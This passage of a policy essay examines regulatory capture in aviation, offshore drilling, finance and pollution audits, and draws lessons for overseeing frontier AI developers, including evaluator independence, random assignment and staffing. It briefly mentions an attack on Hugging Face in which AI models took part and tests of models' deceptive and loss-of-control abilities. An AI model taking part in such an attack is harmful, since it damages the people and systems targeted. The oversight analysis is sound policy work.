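The House investigators called the FAA's weak oversight the "pernicious result of regulatory capture". Republicans on the committee called their report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

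The investigators' best evidence that the FAA deferred to Boeing concerns other parts of the company's aircraft. FAA specialists thought that debris from an exploding engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cable. At least 18 FAA officials recommended against accepting the design, but managers accepted it. In 2019 the FAA's Boeing office refused to let the company remove a copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning, though Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without it. The company appealed, and a week later managers reversed the decision. In both cases the FAA had staff who understood the danger, but their managers overruled them.

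Neither decision caused the crashes. The engineers who might have objected to the redesigned MCAS did not know about it, so managers had no objection to overrule. More independent managers would not have helped much unless someone had also explained the software to them. Lack of knowledge was therefore the more direct cause, though Boeing helped create it.

The delegated employees worked for Boeing. They knew the aircraft well and understood its software, which the FAA's own staff did not. But in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of those who responded said they felt "undue pressure". One delegated employee wrote that year that "there is no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting". The Department of Transportation's inspector general later concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not make these employees independent enough.

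The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel the Transportation Secretary appointed to review the FAA's aircraft certification process, was more favourable. It called the system effective and cited a fall in airline deaths from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. This is a real achievement, and the FAA delegated work throughout. But 1996 was an unusually deadly year, and the 2019 figure cannot include the 346 people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes, because both flights were on foreign airlines. The panel also described its review as collaborative and not intended to find fault.

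The FAA continued to defer to Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the plane fly again. The committee had a Republican chairman, so this criticism did not come only from Democrats.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, and the FAA can now impose larger penalties on manufacturers that pressure delegated staff. In February 2021 the FAA announced that Boeing would pay $1.21 million to settle two pending cases involving alleged pressure, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two were still open by June 2026. One was to update the rule for certifying new versions of old aircraft,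 which had let Boeing treat the 737 MAX as a set of changes to a familiar design.

### The agency that sold the leases

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated the safety of their rigs. On 20 April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months.

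*Deep Water*, the 2011 report of a national commission appointed by President Barack Obama, concluded that the agency had been under pressure to promote drilling since its founding in 1982, because leases and royalties brought the government billions of dollars a year. Delaying a well for safety reasons also delayed that income.

The agency was short of people who understood deepwater drilling. The Interior Department's own review in 2010 found 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, compared with five for 23 on the Pacific coast. Almost half of the inspectors who answered a survey thought their training was insufficient. Some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they had come to inspect, much as the four lawyers had to ask a developer whether its hacking test was sound.

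The gap mattered at BP's well. Four days before the blowout, the company asked MMS to let it place a cement plug much deeper than the rules normally allowed. An MMS official accepted BP's reasons and approved the plan in less than 90 minutes. The commission could not tell what, if anything, the official had done to check that the plan was as safe as the usual method. On the day of the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was leaking. MMS had no rule requiring such a test or explaining how to interpret the result.

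The agency's best-known scandals had less to do with the disaster. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff in Denver had accepted gifts from oil companies, used drugs, and had sex with industry contacts. These employees sold the government's share of oil and gas and did not work on safety. A 2010 report found that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there. Those inspectors worked in a different district from the one that supervised BP's well.

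The industry's quieter influence on safety rules probably did more harm. From the early 1990s the agency considered requiring every offshore operator to have a safety management system. The industry preferred a voluntary standard, and the agency did not require the systems until after the blowout. This is a fairly good case of corrosive capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since the companies had a clear interest, acted on it and got what they wanted for almost 20 years. It is harder to show that the rule would have prevented this accident.

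The quick approval seems to have resulted more from a lack of skill or time. The lack of skill also had political causes. Administrations and Congresses of both parties wanted domestic oil and the income from it, and they did not give the agency the money to keep up as companies moved into deeper water. Weak supervision benefited the government's finances as well as the oil companies. The state, which research on capture often treats as the victim, was also one of the special interests here.

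### Does the revolving door make officials lenient?

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tested the common assumption that officials who hope to work in an industry will go easy on it. The study covered 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. It measured toughness by how much of the damage the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the lawyers named the chief executive as a defendant.

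SEC lawyers who later joined private firms had generally been tougher, although the researchers also found some signs of leniency in smaller groups of cases. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC want someone who knows how to win such cases, and a lawyer can show that best by winning them. Able lawyers might also both win more cases and get better jobs, without one causing the other. Either way, the result does not fit the idea that officials do favours to get their next job.

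In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them than to other applicants. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards rather than spotted better inventions.

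SEC lawyers and patent examiners have different incentives. An SEC lawyer argues against an opponent in public, where future employers can see who is good at it. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people look at, and a generous decision directly benefits the firm.

An official who reviews developer reports would be more like the patent examiner. The reports are largely confidential, the judgments are technical, and a lenient judgment helps a company that might soon be hiring. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, nearly every decision would affect a possible employer. But developers also want to hire people who are good at finding dangerous behaviour in models, and a reviewer could build a reputation for this by being strict. Publishing more of the reviewers' work under their names would make the job more like the SEC lawyer's.

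### What cooling-off periods cost

US federal law limits what officials may do after they leave government. They may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, and some bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Otherwise, former officials can mostly take any job they like.

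*Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) examines wider bans. Some American states temporarily bar the commissioners who regulate electricity and other utilities from taking jobs in those industries. Fewer commissioners in these states later took private-sector jobs, so the laws seem to have done what legislators intended, but the commissioners also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The study compares states that may differ in other ways, and it does not show whether consumers got better decisions. Its findings do support von Knebel's worry that such rules put off good candidates.

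A narrow ban would suit an AI office better than the five-year exclusion in Oldham's initiative, which covers all frontier companies. An official who had reviewed one developer's models might have to wait a year before joining that developer, but could go to a university, an independent evaluator or a company whose reports someone else had handled. In a small office this could still amount to a general ban, because the only biologist would have reviewed every developer's biology tests.

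The state could pay former staff during the wait. If three of the 12 technical staff in the 20-person office described earlier left each year, paying each of them $250,000 to stay out of the industry for a year would cost $750,000, about a tenth of the office's $7.2 million budget. That is a lot of money, but losing good applicants who cannot afford a year without income would be worse.

### When the industry pays the regulator

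In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was taking so long to review new drugs that companies agreed to pay for more reviewers. In return the agency promised to meet deadlines, which are now roughly ten months for an ordinary application and six for an urgent one. The companies' fees now supply about two-thirds of the agency's budget for human drugs.

The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The share of drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons barely changed, at 3.1 percent before the fees and 3.5 percent after. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs approved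 under the new system had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

The deadlines themselves may have done some damage. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the last two months before a deadline. In the original analysis, the odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were more than five times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data and got weaker results. Carpenter's team corrected some errors but stood by the main finding. Because withdrawals are rare, reclassifying a few drugs can change the estimate a lot.

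If Carpenter is right, the trouble came more from the deadlines the agency promised than from who funded it. Deadlines could also rush a regulator funded entirely by taxpayers. But the fees did give companies a say in the agency's priorities, because the agency negotiates the deadlines with them every five years. At first it could not spend the fee money on monitoring drugs after approval, which mattered more to patients than to companies waiting for a decision.

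New York charges developers for supervision but doesn't promise them a quick answer, because its office does not approve models. Oldham's commission would have charged fees and worked to a deadline, and any application it failed to answer in time would have been approved. The FDA's arrangement is safer because the agency can meet a deadline by rejecting an application or sending back a list of faults. If a state ever requires approval for frontier models, it could copy the FDA's arrangement and pause the deadline while it waits for a developer's answers.

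### Splitting promotion from safety

After the Gulf disaster, the Interior Department split the Minerals Management Service into three bodies. One collected revenue, another leased the seabed, and a third enforced safety rules. The split removed the most obvious conflict of interest but did not fix the shortage of engineers. In 2016 the GAO reported that restructuring at the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced its rules.

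The FAA had been through a similar reform. Its founding law required it to promote aviation as well as make it safe, and Congress removed most of the promotional duty in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida. Twenty years later, FAA managers were still siding with Boeing over their own specialists. An agency can want an industry to succeed even without a legal duty to promote it, particularly when the leading company is a large exporter and employer.

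Separating promotion from oversight is still worthwhile because it costs little and makes conflicts of interest easier to see. The European Union's AI Office both promotes European AI and supervises the companies that build it. Moving its safety unit elsewhere would make clear who is responsible for a lenient decision, though both offices would still belong to governments that want to win a technological race.

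### Making the regulator publish

Some direct evidence supports publication duties. American bank regulators usually kept their enforcement orders secret until 1989, when Congress required them to publish the orders. Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that regulators afterwards issued more orders, intervened sooner, and relied more on information that outsiders could see. An official who knows that others will read a decision has more reason to act on an obvious problem, and perhaps less reason to act on a subtle one that is hard to explain.

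An AI office could publish a short decision on every report it reviews, stating what it checked, what it asked for and whether it was satisfied, while leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Even with those omissions, outsiders could notice if the office was always more lenient with one company. They will not be able to compare companies this way using California's annual summary, because the incidents in it are anonymized.

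Publication works only if somebody reads what is published. That is more likely in AI than in offshore drilling, because journalists, academics and rival developers follow frontier models closely, and some of them can tell a weak test from a strong one.

### A seat for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose "tripartism", in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company as a full participant. The group could see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and take a violator to court if the regulator will not. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group, which would have no industry jobs or budget to protect.

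They recognize that the group could also be captured, or could be so zealous that it blocks reasonable compromises. They propose making its seat contestable, so that a rival group can win it by arguing that it would represent the public better.

Many American states have an official advocate who represents consumers when utilities ask to raise their prices. In *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector*, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators allowed utilities lower returns where such an advocate existed. This is encouraging, although electricity consumers have a fairly clear common interest in paying less.

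The public's interest in AI is less clear. One group might want a model stopped because it could help someone make a weapon, while another might want it released because it could help find a medicine. Giving either group the seat would decide the dispute in advance. A representative who saw everything would also know how to defeat a developer's safeguards. A state could begin by employing an advocate with security clearance, access to the reports and a duty to publish any disagreement with the office's decisions.

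### What carries over to AI

The AI laws already delegate more to companies than the FAA did. The FAA delegated 87 percent of the certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, but it had the power to take tasks back. Under SB 53, developers choose, run and interpret all their own tests, and no state employee repeats any of them.

The FAA failed to use that power on MCAS partly because it let Boeing identify what was new. An AI office that waits for developers to point out their most worrying results will have the same problem. It could instead choose some topics itself each year, without notice, and request the full record behind them. It could also ask, as FAA staff did too late, whether an independent reader could understand the system from the documents alone. Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would have failed this test,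 because readers could not have learned from it how close the company was to that threshold. This comparison does not show that Anthropic shared Boeing's motives. Boeing's employees wrote that they wanted less scrutiny, and no such record exists for Anthropic.

Someone also has to see all the relevant information. The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had changed, but the people responsible for training did not. California divides AI oversight among three agencies, and the law does not provide for all three to see the confidential summaries of internal risks.

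The small number of AI developers makes some remedies harder to use. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect favouritism because patent examiners make huge numbers of comparable decisions. An office that reviews six companies might make only 24 decisions a year, so even a strong bias could go undetected for a long time. A narrow cooling-off rule leaves departing reviewers few places to work, and an office funded by fees depends on a few companies for its budget. But an office can easily rotate its reviewers among six companies so that nobody spends years with the same contacts.

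Speed is a bigger difference. The FAA took five years to certify the 737 MAX, and part of the guidance it used was about 50 years old. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a regulator could rely on an outdated assumption about how to test them for several generations before anyone replaced it. Some reforms after the Gulf disaster took ten years, which would be far too slow for AI.

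Aviation also has an agreed measure of failure, deaths per 100 million passengers. When two new aircraft of the same type crashed within five months, the problem was obvious, and investigators could use the flight recorders to find the cause. Frontier AI has no equivalent measure. An office could approve weak tests for years without a visible accident, either because the models were safe or because it had been lucky. Critics would have to judge the office by its reasoning, so before a report arrives, it should write down what result would make it reject the report. If it then accepts that result from one company and not from another, it will have to explain why.

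## Can outside evaluators or an industry-run body supply the missing expertise?

Outside evaluators can supply much of the skill that government offices lack, but an evaluator that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please it. In 2026 California passed two laws to vet private evaluators, the head of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by 31 December. A field experiment on pollution audits in India suggests that governments get more honest reports when they assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and re-check their work. A state that took all these steps for frontier models would still need about six staff of its own.

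### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea behind California's new laws in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It would license private regulators that could show how they would meet that target, and every company in the industry would have to hire one. The private regulators would write the detailed rules and check their clients. If a regulator's clients missed the target, the government could withdraw its licence.

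This arrangement puts the expertise in private regulators, which can pay experts more than a government can, and the companies they regulate bear the cost. The state still sets the target. Competition gives each private regulator a reason to look for cheaper and better tests, and a government office with no rivals lacks that reason.

Competition could just as easily reward leniency, because a developer will prefer whichever regulator causes it the least trouble. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring results. That could work for cars, which have enough accidents to count, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a thousand, while a lax one allows two in a thousand. After 20 years, the strict regulator has a 98 percent chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 96 percent chance.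 The government could not tell them apart by their results, so it would have to judge their methods, which requires the same expertise it was relying on the regulators to supply.

### California's private verifiers

An early version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organizations to certify AI models for three years at a time, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That would have given developers equally strong reasons to get certified and to look for the easiest certifier.

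Legislators dropped the presumption and replaced the Attorney General's role with a seven-member standards commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could know enough about auditing in every industry that uses AI. Legislators later dropped the commission too. The law that Newsom signed on 9 September gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI.

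*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the company it assesses. A verifier may charge that company a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the verifier's conclusions. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers, including for misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

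The ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the most obvious kind of bribe, but a developer can still hire a different verifier the next year. A verifier that wants to keep its client therefore has a reason to be lenient.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, and those that do get little legal protection, because in a lawsuit the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know a great deal that the agency doesn't. Each is likely to object to a standard that favours a rival, but none has much reason to object to one that is easy for everyone.

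A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its safety framework without assessing whether the tests were any good.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules on independence:

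- Auditors may not audit their own work, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- For 12 months after leaving a company, its former employees may not audit anything there for which they had material responsibility.
- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while the audit lasts.

A draft of the law would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them accept a job there within days of signing the report.

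The most useful rule may be that auditors must describe any important gaps in their information and access. METR did this voluntarily when it published a table of what it could and could not discuss about Anthropic. But under AB 1405 the auditor gives the report to the company, and nobody has to send a copy to the state, so an official might learn of a damning audit only if someone complains about the auditor.

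Even for a register of auditors, the Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That is at least $2 million more than California proposed to give the Department of Justice and the emergency office for SB 53. However, the register covers auditors of all kinds of AI, and the estimate was for a July 2025 version of the bill, which legislators later changed.

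The Governor of California has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws, and the November report on which Hadfield advised recommends making independent testing compulsory. Illinois has already gone further than California with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, and publish a summary of the findings. The state's Attorney General and emergency agency can see the full audit. The auditors check whether a developer complied with the law, which is easier to determine than whether its model is safe.

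### A FINRA for AI

Brokerage firms in the United States answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that they fund. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous biological, hacking and deceptive abilities. They would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process was shown to work, they would have to go through it to release a model in the United States. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

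The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says such a body could work, but lists five problems the body's designers must solve. One of the paper's three writers is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and another is a former chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute.

The writers list independence first. They compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board. The writers warn of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

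The body would also hold secrets that FINRA never has to handle. Its early access to every leading model would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If the intelligence agencies took charge of it, the public might learn little of what it found. If it avoided sensitive subjects, the United States could first hear of a dangerous ability from an adversary.

Foreign governments may not accept standards from a body that American companies pay for, and citizens may not trust a body that ignores jobs and privacy. The writers also point out that an evaluator without guaranteed access can test only what a company chooses to show it, and that most people who can test frontier models well now work in the private sector. The body would also have no settled science of testing to apply.

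One proposal would split the funding three ways from the start. Nobody in the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium. Evaluation would be run and funded separately. This would make it harder for a company to influence the pass mark by threatening to withhold its fees.

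### FINRA's own record

An industry-funded body can pay salaries that a government agency could not match. FINRA's chief executive, for example, has earned more than $2 million a year. FINRA also publishes a database of financial advisers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used it to show that about 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA therefore let outsiders measure misconduct but allowed many offenders to keep working in the industry.

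FINRA's worst failure concerned Allen Stanford, who defrauded investors of about $7 billion. A special committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that it had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, although it had no authority over the advisory business where most of the fraud took place. The SEC, a government agency that did have authority, also missed it despite several detailed complaints. These cases don't support the idea that private funding buys enough skill to catch a determined cheat, though they also don't show that an industry-funded regulator is worse than a public one.

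In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, the industry-run body that oversees US brokerage firms, from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court found that a private body probably cannot use such a power without government review. A private AI body that wanted to block a model might likewise have to wait for an official to review the evidence, and that official would need to understand it.

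FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so losing one usually has little effect on its income. An AI body funded equally by six developers would lose a sixth of its income if one left during the voluntary period. Its members would also write the conditions for new competitors to enter the market, the kind of power that Stigler expected an industry to seek.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration began with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President published on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed it. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

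*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies accepted deadlines for their promises in December. By 31 December, each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

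The auditors provide the expertise, and the developers fund the work. Nobody outside the companies has much authority, because a developer that ignores its auditor breaks only a voluntary agreement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making that agreement legally binding.

Two people at audit firms want rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who will audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. The argument is sound, though both firms could gain from rules that favour established auditors. Suppose a thorough audit costs $1 million and a superficial one costs $100,000. Either would let a developer tell the White House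 that it had kept its promise, so a developer with no other reason to be audited will buy the cheaper one.

### What happened in Gujarat

The objection to developers choosing and paying their evaluators is hard to test, because usually nobody knows what an honest audit would have found. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested the same objection in pollution audits for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

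The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Working with the state regulator, the researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and picked 233 at random for a new system, leaving the other 240 under the old one. For the 233, they made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
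2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Technicians took measurements at factories under the old system too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 percent actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many had made up a passing number without measuring anything.

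Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. The fixed fee was also higher than the usual price of an audit, so some auditors may have done better work because they could afford to. A state that copied only the random assignment might see much less improvement.

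Pollution is also easier to check than a model's abilities. Technicians with working instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney and can compare them with a numerical legal limit, whereas honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR and Anthropic did. A re-check would still catch an evaluator that had left out refusals or skipped a test, but an evaluator could still make a lenient judgment that nobody could prove wrong.

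### Letting the state assign the evaluator

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would adopt part of the Gujarat system by having the state assign evaluators to large frontier developers. Newsweek quotes Bauer-Kahan as promising independent evaluation "at every step—from development to deployment". The bill's emergency powers would let California act on what the evaluators found.

| | SB 813 | FINRA-style body | White House Accord | AB 1 |
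|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Developer | The body tests models itself | Developer | State |
| Must developers take part? | No | Not at first | No | Yes, if they are large |
| Who could act on a bad result? | Nobody new | The body, once review is compulsory | The developer and its board | California's emergency office |

Assigning evaluators would not be enough if developers still negotiated the evaluator's fee, because a company could reward a friendly report with a larger contract. A policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 recommends paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund, so that they do not depend on any one developer. It would also let evaluators see unredacted risk reports, question staff and use the most capable models, and would generally leave them free to criticize a developer's conduct. But the framework would let companies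 keep "proprietary details" confidential, and a company could try to stretch that phrase to cover most of what METR wanted to publish about its research speed.

In 2024, Anthropic asked California to drop its planned regulator. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants outsiders to test powerful AI models for four dangers and the government to block the release of any that fail. He wants to follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, although that agency let Boeing's own employees do most of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

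Letting officials choose the evaluator creates a different danger. A governor could send a strict evaluator to a company that had funded an opponent and a lenient one to a large employer. Assigning evaluators at random largely removes that power, provided officials cannot control which evaluators are in the pool.

Congress has considered assignment before. After the financial crisis, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's plan to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to certain new securities, so that banks could no longer choose the agency likely to give them a good rating. The final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the plan. AB 1 may face similar resistance, especially from companies that already have an evaluator they like.

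### A small and close-knit market

Choosing evaluators by draw requires several qualified candidates. In its letter opposing AB 1405, a coalition of trade associations called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards, professional rules and resources. The coalition had an interest in avoiding audits, but its criticism is largely fair. Legislators had removed audit requirements from several earlier California bills, including SB 53.

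The shortage of auditors partly sustains itself. Legislators hesitate to require audits while auditors are scarce, and few people will start an audit firm until clients are required to hire one. The Illinois law and the White House Accord may break this circle by creating demand for audits. Accounting firms could enter the market quickly, because AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. These firms have plenty of trained auditors, but few of them will have tested a frontier model.

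Demand for qualified evaluators could grow faster than supply. The draft Great American AI Act would require developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. If each review covered four dangers in as much depth as METR's work, six developers would need about 29 full-time evaluators between them, twice as many as for yearly reviews. Governments and AI companies are already competing for such people.

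Many evaluators have ties to developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and evaluators who once worked for a developer may still own its shares. Even a non-profit that takes no fees can depend on a developer for its tools. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigation also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so there is no sign that the gift softened them. But an investigator who needs $400,000 of credits from the company under investigation has to keep that company's goodwill until the work is done.

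In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done very well on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had built. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, and Epoch withheld some as a check. The score may have been sound, but readers needed to know about the arrangement to decide how far to trust it.

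Random assignment does not remove this kind of dependence. If only three evaluators are qualified and one is drawn at random each year, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting the same one the next year. All three would also want access to that developer's next model for their own research. A state could reduce the dependence by giving assigned evaluators a legal right of access and paying for their computing time.

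Evaluators also have an interest in laws that create work for them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit that studies and tests AI models, helped write *Trust but Verify*, which recommends that California strengthen its system of evaluation. Legislators need this kind of advice, but they should remember that evaluators would get the resulting contracts.

### Who judges the evaluators?

An office with no technical staff could not tell a good evaluator from a bad one, yet it would have to decide which evaluators to license, what to ask them, and whether they had avoided the hard question in their reports. It would be in the same position as the four lawyers who misread the hacking test, except that it would rely on an evaluator's explanation instead of the developer's.

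If we keep the assumption of six developers and four dangers, there are 24 outside reviews a year. Suppose the state reads each one carefully, which takes a person one week, and repeats five randomly chosen reviews in full. The reading takes 24 person-weeks and the repeats take 135, at 27 each. The total is 159 person-weeks, so the smallest team that could do this is about three and a half people working 45 weeks a year.

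Covering the subjects would also take at least about four technical staff: a security engineer, someone who knows both biology and chemistry, and two machine-learning evaluators for loss of control and automated research. Besides these four, the state would need a lawyer to write contracts and enforce access, and a manager to run the draw, pay the evaluators and check their conflicts of interest.

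That makes six people, who would cost about $2.2 million a year at the rates California has used for technical and other posts, compared with $7.2 million for the 20-person office described earlier. Eight people would be safer, because the state would have some cover when a specialist resigned. Neither staffing level includes people to investigate incidents or decide on an emergency shutdown.

If private evaluators cost as much as the state's own technical staff, 24 full outside reviews would cost an extra $6.2 million or so a year. Outsourcing therefore wouldn't make expert review much cheaper, but it would let the state use people who would never take a government job. If the six developers paid equally into a central fund, each would owe about $1 million, roughly 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that California counts as a large developer.

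Five re-checks would deter cheating only if the penalty were severe. If an evaluator softened one report, the chance that the report would be re-checked is about 21 percent. If it softened four, the chance that at least one would be re-checked rises to about 64 percent. An evaluator might not take that risk if it could lose its licence, but it probably would if the only penalty were a request for corrections.

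The state could shrink the team further by paying a rival evaluator to do the re-checks. But when the two evaluators disagreed, each would blame the other's methods while competing for the other's contracts. The state would still need at least one or two people on its own payroll who could read both sets of transcripts and decide which evaluator was right.
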